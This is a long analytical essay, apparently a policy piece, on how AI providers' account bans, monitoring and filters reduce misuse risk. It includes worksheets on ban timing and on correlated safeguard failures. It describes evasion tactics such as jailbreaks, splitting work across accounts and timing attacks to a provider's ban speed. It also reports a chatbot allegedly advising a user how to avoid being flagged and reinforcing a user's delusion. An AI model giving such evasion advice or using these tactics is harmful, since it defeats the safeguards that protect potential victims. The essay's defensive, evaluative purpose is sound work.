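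Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what British Columbia had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Civil liberties groups worry that it goes too far. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, warns that AI companies will become intermediaries between their users and the police, under threat of fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. A company could not be fined directly for ignoring a guideline, but one unsure of its obligations may report too much to be safe. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the constitutional rights that the bill affects, *Bill C-34* (2026), includes the protection against unreasonable search.

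The US Stored Communications Act allows but does not oblige communications companies to give the authorities a customer's messages if the companies believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It is not settled how far the Act covers chatbots. Its emphasis on emergencies may be one reason companies choose thresholds with words like "imminent".

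State proposals concentrate on interrupting the conversation. A California bill, the PAUSE Act, covers statements that reasonably indicate an intention to harm oneself or others, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the April 2026 version, a companion chatbot would have to show a warning, and after two such statements within 72 hours it would have to pause the conversation and direct the user to a suicide and crisis line (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts American chatbot bills under headings such as age verification, content safety and harm prevention, but has no separate heading for reporting threats to the police.

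Pausing a conversation avoids most of the privacy problem because nobody outside the company learns what the user wrote. For the same reason, the pause does nothing if the user closes the warning and keeps planning elsewhere.

### Warning the intended victims

A warning can help protect a victim even if the police do nothing. In March 2026 a man in Pittsburgh pleaded guilty to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. Court documents show he had used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. If a provider learns from such conversations whom a user means to attack and warns that person, they could stay somewhere else, tell an employer, or ask a court for protection.

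Before warning a victim, the provider has to identify them, and a conversation may contain only a first name. The police can often work out who it is, so the warning may have to go through them. A mistaken warning frightens someone who was never in danger, reveals a private conversation, and may start the confrontation it was supposed to prevent.

A warning also protects only the people it reaches. If the magazine's description of the first Tumbler Ridge account is right, the user discussed a shopping mall as the target in June 2025. A warning to the mall would then have protected none of the eight people who died. A report to the police might have protected them, because it is about the attacker and stays useful if she changes her target.

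OpenAI already notifies some people other than the police, but it does not notify intended victims. Since autumn 2025, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert when the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April 2026 the company was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Both features are mainly for users who may need support themselves.

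Such an alert might still protect relatives, who are sometimes the first victims. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother before she went to the school. In Connecticut in August 2025, a man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she had tried to poison him. But an alert can put a relative in more danger if the user finds out and sees it as a betrayal.

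Organisations are easier to warn than individuals. A company under attack has a public address and often a security team, and it can change stolen passwords or remove any hidden access that remains after the ban. Anthropic notified organisations affected by the 2025 espionage campaign. An agent can extract a database within hours, so a warning the next morning comes too late to protect that database, though it may still stop the attackers from returning for another.

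### Improving filters against the next user

A provider that finds out how someone got past its filters can repair them so that the same method fails for everyone else, while a ban stops at most one user. The repair does not protect the first user's victims if that user already has what they need. It only stops later attempts, so its benefit depends on how soon it is made and how many people would otherwise have used the gap. If 20 users a week find the gap, a repair after one week comes too late to stop 20 of them, and a repair after eight weeks comes too late to stop 160.

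Engineers learn from accidents in the same way. The British rules on fuel tanks came too late to prevent the Buncefield accident, but they made the automatic shut-off more reliable at other depots. In the calculation, repairing a filter lowers its probability of failure in every later scenario, but not in the scenario that exposed the fault.

A better filter can also stop the original user on a new account, even if the provider doesn't recognise them. This matters in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the checks for returning users failed. If OpenAI had used what it learned in June 2025 to improve its safeguards, the second account might not have received some of the answers it reportedly did. The company can also train the chatbot not to repeat its reported advice on how to avoid being flagged.

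In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got through its safeguards because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. It also found that the safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training can degrade. By April 2026 it said it had improved the model's recognition of warning signs across such conversations.

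One informal test suggests that the repairs were incomplete. In early April 2026, about two months after the shooting, a Mother Jones reporter again asked ChatGPT about rifles, this time adding a remark that could have suggested a plan to shoot many targets quickly. The chatbot gave detailed tips and encouragement. But a sport shooter could have made the same remark, so the test shows how hard it is to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones as much as it shows a failure.

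A stricter threshold also blocks more novelists, hunters and frightened people looking for information. Training the filter on the specific method that worked may block fewer harmless users, but a misuser can then look for a slightly different method. A provider can repair only the gaps it knows about, and it won't learn of a gap if its monitoring misses the same requests as its filter.

### When a ban ends the provider's view of the user

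A ban without a police referral can make matters worse. While the account is open, the provider can see whether vague fantasies turn into a plan. After the ban, the user may move to another company that knows nothing about the earlier conversations, or return to the same one and appear to be a new customer. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk by cutting ties and letting the person use another chatbot.

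Suppose a user has a 30 percent chance of later writing something that clearly meets the threshold for a referral, and reviewers would have an 80 percent chance of noticing it in time. If the provider keeps the account open and watches it, the chance of a timely referral is 24 percent. If the provider bans the user without telling anyone, the chance falls to zero unless it recognises the person's next account.

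Leaving the account open also has risks, because the user may get useful answers and the conversations themselves may encourage the violence. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment specialist in Vancouver, describes vulnerable people who look to chatbots for validation and can put together a plan of action in minutes. OpenAI argues that a ban also shows users that they have crossed a line, which may be enough to stop some of them. A provider could reduce the danger by restricting the account to harmless topics while monitoring it, but the user would probably notice and leave.

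The case for leaving an account open and watching it also depends on whether the provider keeps reviewing it. If nobody does, the user continues to get help with no benefit to potential victims. OpenAI's reviewers reportedly face a backlog, so a promise to monitor thousands of worrying accounts may offer little protection.

A provider that bans someone over violence should use a lower threshold for police referral than it would for an account it continues to monitor, because the ban may be its last chance to make that decision, as it was for OpenAI in June 2025. If the account stays open, the provider can postpone the decision and review the account again later.

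## How much credit a ban earns in a risk calculation

Police referrals, warnings to victims and filter repairs each prevent harm in their own way, so an analyst should credit them separately from the ban. The analyst can account for the ban itself in four ways, and choosing the wrong one can change the estimated harm severalfold.

### Four ways to enter a ban

| Entry | When it applies | What changes in the calculation |
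|---|---|---|
| Protection layer | The ban comes before the last help the user needs, losing access stops the rest, and the ban still works when other safeguards fail | The harm happens less often |
| Mitigation | Some harm has happened, and more would follow if the user kept the account | The harm happens as often but is smaller |
| Fewer later initiating events | The user would have started another harmful project, and the ban stops them from doing so | Later scenarios start less often |
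| No credit | The user already has what they need or switches at once to another account or model, or nobody has evidence that the ban works | Nothing |

The earlier example of a scam that would rob 100 people illustrates the mitigation entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten such scams start each year. In eight, the provider bans the account after 30 victims and the fraudster gives up. In the other two, the provider never bans the account. The total is 8 × 30 + 2 × 100 = 440 victims a year, compared with 1,000 without bans.

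An analyst who treated the ban as a protection layer would leave the eight scams out entirely and count only 2 × 100 = 200 victims. *Incorporating Consequence Mitigation into LOPA* warns against this error.

Counting the ban twice makes the error worse. The two scams left after the analyst removes eight are the ones in which the ban failed, so nothing limited their damage. If the analyst assumes that bans limited it anyway and assigns 30 victims to each, the total is 60, less than a seventh of the correct figure.

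Double counting is harder to spot when the analyst takes the initiating frequency from a provider's records. Suppose ten fraudsters would each run three scams a year, but the provider bans each of them after the first scam and only five return to run the other two. They run 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 scams instead of 30. If the analyst takes the 20 from last year's records, which already reflect the bans, and subtracts another third to account for bans, the estimate wrongly falls to about 13.

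A limit on attempts can cause the same problem. If the provider closes accounts after five blocked tries, the estimate of the filter's failure probability for a whole project may already be based on nobody getting more than five. In that case, the estimate includes the ban's effect, and the ban should get further credit only if monitoring also catches users whose answers got through.

An analyst can credit one ban twice if it prevents two different harms. For example, a ban might interrupt a scam in March and keep the same person from starting another in June. The analyst counts the first effect in the March scenario and the second as a reduction in the frequency of later scams.

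### When the filter and the ban fail together

Suppose a filter fails to stop 10 percent of harmful projects, and the ban process fails 20 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so 2 percent of projects would get past both. This is correct only if the ban process works as well on the projects the filter missed as on the others. In general,

chance that both fail = chance that the filter fails × chance that the ban fails when the filter has failed.

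If reviewers look only at accounts the filter has flagged, they never see the projects it missed, so the ban fails whenever the filter does and the joint failure rate stays at 10 percent. If the ban fails in 80 percent of the cases the filter misses, the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 harmful projects.

| How the provider finds accounts to ban | Filter misses | Ban also fails on these | Ban fails on the 900 the filter caught | Both fail |
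|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the filter | 100 | 20 | 180 | 2% |
| Mostly through the filter's flags | 100 | 80 | 120 | 8% |
| Only through the filter's flags | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

In every row, the ban fails in 200 of the 1,000 cases, so a provider that measured only this average failure rate couldn't tell which row described its own system. The ban cuts the remaining harm by 80% in the top row, by 20% in the middle row, and not at all in the bottom row.

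Under strict layer-of-protection analysis, analysts don't have to estimate the overlap. When two safeguards share a cause of failure, Primatech advises crediting only one. Analysts may choose the one that fails more often, to be conservative, or the one that has to act first. Here the first choice gives a combined failure rate of 20 percent, and the second gives 10 percent. The 10 percent figure is more accurate, because two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one fails alone. A ban process that fails 20 percent of the time also falls short of the tenfold risk reduction customarily required of a protection layer, so a strict analyst would give it no credit even if it were fully independent.

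Bans and classifiers can both fail without an attacker defeating them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Bans that relied only on flags from those classifiers would have been unavailable for the same 11 months. The gap affected contractors, whom the company could presumably identify, so a similar gap in a public service would be more dangerous.

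A ban is more independent of the filter when something else can also trigger it. Figures on child abuse material show how much a second signal can add. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic filed 12,614 reports because an image matched a known one, and another 2,018 because a classifier detected material that matching could not. Those 2,018 were about 14 percent of the two groups combined.

For hacking or weapons, the other signals are mainly patterns across a whole account and reports from outside the company. A second classifier isn't always an independent signal. In 2024 Anthropic described a possible design in which a cheap model would scan conversations after users had received the answers and pass anything suspicious to a more advanced model. If the trick that got past the filter also got past the cheap model, the advanced model would never receive the conversation.

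Outside reports don't depend on the filter, but they often come late. Suppose outsiders report 50 of the 100 projects the filter missed, but only ten before the harm occurs. Bans based on these reports lower the joint failure rate only from 10 to 9 percent, even though the provider eventually closes the accounts behind half of the missed projects.

A provider can also make its bans look worse by improving its filter. Anthropic planned to update its real-time classifiers with data from its slower monitoring. Suppose the filter misses 100 projects in 1,000 and monitoring catches 80 of them. After training on those 80, the filter learns to block 60 of them. It now misses only 40 projects, of which monitoring catches 20, so the ban's failure rate on the filter's misses has risen from 20 to 50 percent. The joint failure rate is still 2 percent, but the provider now stops 60 projects before delivering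 the answer instead of afterwards. An analyst who updated the filter's failure rate but kept the old 20 percent for bans would underestimate the joint failure rate as 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent.

### A worksheet for three scenarios

The worksheet below uses invented numbers. In each scenario, 100 people a year attempt serious misuse, and the filter fails to stop ten of them. The detection rate applies only to those ten, so the calculation doesn't assume that the filter and the ban are independent. The agent scenario appears twice, once with slow enforcement and once with fast.

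| | One decisive answer | Project of several weeks | Agent intrusion, office-hours review | Agent intrusion, automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the filter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Time the user still needs the account | None | 30 days | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Monitoring detects the misuse | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ban then comes in time | 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Losing the account then ends the attempt | Not applicable | 70% | 80% | 80% |
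| Ban prevents the harm | 0% | 50% | 6% | 58% |
| Harmful outcomes a year | 10 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The bottom rows come from multiplying the probabilities. For the several-week project, the ban prevents the harm with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, so about five of the ten attempts still succeed.

In the scenario with one decisive answer, the provider bans eight of the ten users and prevents none of the harm. Those eight bans would count as much in its published totals as any others. They may prevent later projects, but that benefit should be credited in a different scenario.

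The two agent columns assume the same model, users and detection rate, and differ only in how fast the provider acts. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the provider's chance of acting in time prevents another 0.64 intrusions a year. Moving from office-hours review to automatic suspension prevents about five more a year, which raises the ban's credit from almost none to substantial.

For the longer project, the provider has plenty of time, and the result depends more on whether banned users can continue elsewhere. If losing the account ended only 20 percent of attempts instead of 70 percent, harmful outcomes would rise from 5.0 to 8.6 a year. A provider in that position would gain more from better identity checks than from faster reviews.

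Even the best column shows much less than a tenfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would require the provider to succeed about 97 percent of the time at each of the three steps, since 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 is just over 0.9. Bans will therefore rarely qualify as full protection layers under the engineers' rules, though halving the number of serious attacks is very valuable.

Halving the filter's failure rate would halve the harm in every column, as long as monitoring still caught the same share of the remaining failures. Even a perfect ban process would not reduce the harm in the one-answer scenario.

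### What current documents claim for bans

Estimates like these have become more important because companies now rely on safeguards to show that their models are safe. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, companies previously said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons, so these companies have to prevent such people from misusing them.

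The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. In the first step, the developer turns a rule against cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for such attacks. A ban after an attack enforces the rule but doesn't meet this requirement, because the user has already used the model for the attack.

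The institute lists system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards, which keep that person out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective. A ban fits best as an access safeguard, and a filter repair as a maintenance safeguard. The institute's summary of the principles does not mention bans or how long they take.

Clymer and colleagues give bans a more explicit role in their safety case, which includes the claim that "the time-cost of bans is conservatively estimated and accounted for". That time-cost reflects how long a banned user needs to return, but not how long the provider takes to ban them. The paper's main test records each would-be ban, so it could also be used to estimate how long banning takes.

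Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.1, from April, has recommendations for developers whose models could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These developers should limit what the models will do "and/or" have ways of "quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations", and they should make a strong case that these measures are hard to get around. The policy does not define "quickly" there.

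The words "and/or" seem to allow a developer to rely on detection and enforcement alone. That might be adequate for a project that needs months of help, but it would be inadequate for one that needs only a single answer. Anthropic's own plan is stricter, since the company promises real-time classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. Anthropic's notes on later versions, up to 3.3 in May 2026, list no change to the wording on detection.

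Anthropic's more detailed documents also put most weight on safeguards other than bans. In an earlier 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the headings for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Bans presumably follow from offline monitoring, but they have no heading of their own.

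Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) claims that in each case "we disrupted the activity". That can be true even if the harm continues, as the case of the Malian surveillance platform showed. Neither this claim nor the company's half-yearly totals show how long it took to ban an account.

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is even less specific. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that it gives "only illustrative examples of safeguards against malicious users". The institute also criticised Anthropic's safeguards, as they stood before the 2026 rewrite, for lacking "actionable and measurable protocols".

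OpenAI comes closest to publishing a time to ban. It has a seven-day threshold for organisations and aims to revoke access immediately after deciding on a ban. But these rules describe how OpenAI intends to act, and an analyst would still need to know how long a ban actually takes.

Other comparisons suggest the same gap across the industry. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) summarises the misuse safeguards in three companies' plans, and all three summaries include monitoring but none mentions bans. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers user monitoring and describes the whole field of such safeguards as nascent.

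Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document from a nonprofit evaluator, shows how a company might put the Code's terms into practice. Its headings include post-market monitoring, adequacy assessments and serious incident reporting. A company could report its time to ban under the first two, but none of the headings is specifically about bans. Companies report serious incidents to regulators after harm has occurred, so these reports can improve later safeguards but don't make an earlier ban preventive.

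On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable models) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. This decision may be the clearest sign of how the company weighs its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

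Anthropic already had monitoring and bans, and evidently did not think they could make up for weak classifiers. This fits the worksheet, in which a better filter helps in every scenario but a better ban helps only in some. However, Anthropic also uses its classifiers to decide whom to ban, so we can't tell from the pause how much it would trust bans that didn't depend on them.

### Attackers who adapt

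A filter's past failure rate predicts its future rate less reliably than a mechanical valve's does, because misuse is deliberate and misusers can adapt. If a filter stops 90 percent of misusers in January, the other 10 percent may share their methods, and by March the filter may stop far fewer. Misusers can also learn how long a provider takes to ban people and finish sooner, or split a project among several accounts so that none shows a clear pattern. A measured failure probability may therefore be out of date before anyone uses it, and multiplying several such probabilities can make a guess look like a rigorous estimate.

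Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It writes in the policy that it expects to keep meeting its standard for chemical and biological weapons, but cannot make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

The size of the error depends partly on how fast the provider repairs its safeguards. Suppose a filter normally fails 10 percent of the time, but twice a year someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats it completely until the provider repairs it.

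| Time to repair | Share of the year without a working filter | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 30 days | 16% | 25% |
| 90 days | 49% | 54% |

A provider that repairs the filter within a day can keep using the original failure rate of 10 percent. If the repair takes a month, the true average is 25 percent. If misusers also make attempts three times as often while the jailbreak works, the average rises to 43 percent. Bans that rely on the same filter also fail during that time.

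Defenders of the method can reply that an analyst can give a range for each type of attacker instead of one fixed number, as in this invented example.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Filter fails | Ban fails after the filter has failed | Harmful outcomes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90 | 5–10% | 30–60% | 1.4–5.4 |
| Experienced criminals | 9 | 30–60% | 60–90% | 1.6–4.9 |
| State-backed team | 1 | 80–100% | 95–100% | 0.8–1.0 |
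| Total | 100 | | | 3.7–11.3 |

If the provider banned nobody, the totals would be 8.0 on the optimistic assumptions and 15.4 on the pessimistic ones. Bans therefore reduce the harm by a factor of somewhere between 1.4 and 2.1. The range is wide, but it shows that bans are worth having and that they can't replace a good filter. Almost all of the reduction is in harm from novices and criminals, so a provider worried mainly about the state-backed team should spend its money on something else.

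Clymer and colleagues, whose safety case covers only novices, also address the problem of outdated numbers. Their hypothetical developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays red team contractors a bonus for finding serious weaknesses and drops those who do much worse than the others. To check whether a repair works, it can make several variations of a jailbreak and give each to a different tester.

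Frequent testing is becoming more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Such a system can retest a filter after every change, while a bounty takes weeks or months.

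Bans are harder to test than classifiers. Software can send a classifier thousands of requests in an afternoon, but a test of bans has to include human reviewers, who may take days, and people who try to come back under false identities.

The objection therefore holds for any single failure probability measured before release and never updated. Estimated ranges that the provider regularly checks are still useful, because a provider that refuses to estimate how often its bans fail must make the same decisions about release and staffing without knowing where its safeguards are weakest. It is probably most sensible to give bans no credit against state-backed teams, who may prepare a new method in secret and use it only once.

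### What an auditor would need to measure

To decide how much credit a provider's bans deserve, an auditor would need:

1. The time from the first harmful request to the flag, the decision and the closing of the account, separately for each kind of misuse. The auditor needs the slowest cases as well as the median.
2. The help each user had received by then. The auditor could score it as Clymer and colleagues score their red team's answers.
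3. The share of projects missed by the filter that monitoring catches in time.
4. The signal that started each ban, such as a filter's flag, a pattern across the account or an outside report. Anthropic already separates most of its child-safety reports by method of detection.
5. The share of traffic that the filter and the monitoring actually cover, including contractors and business customers.
6. The share of banned users who return, how long they need, and how often the provider fails to recognise testers who do the same.
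7. The number of harmless users who lose their accounts.
8. The date of every change to the filter or the monitoring, because a change can make earlier measurements obsolete.

The third measurement shows how independent the ban is of the filter, and it requires many tests. Suppose an auditor wants to be 95 percent confident that the ban process fails on no more than 10 percent of the projects the filter misses. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of 29 successes in 29 tests would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7 percent. The auditor therefore needs 29 test projects that get past the filter, and the provider has to ban the tester in time in all of them. If the filter stops 90 percent of projects, testers have to attempt about 290 to get 29 past it.

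The auditor needs to know how well monitoring handles attempts that are good enough to get past the filter. Switching off the filter for the test accounts would save a lot of work but give the wrong answer, because most of the attempts reaching monitoring would be crude ones that the filter would normally have stopped.

Anthropic has already done some testing of this kind on its monitoring of internal use of its models. The appendix on that monitoring in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on evaluating the automated offline monitoring. An auditor would want similar tests of customer monitoring, including how long it takes to ban an account.

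Outside assessors could also ask companies how long they take to ban accounts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company can commit in its framework to measuring its time to ban, but an auditor needs access to the company's records to check the result.

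According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. If employee-like access extends to enforcement records, evaluators could calculate the time to ban from the exact dates that Anthropic leaves out of its case studies.
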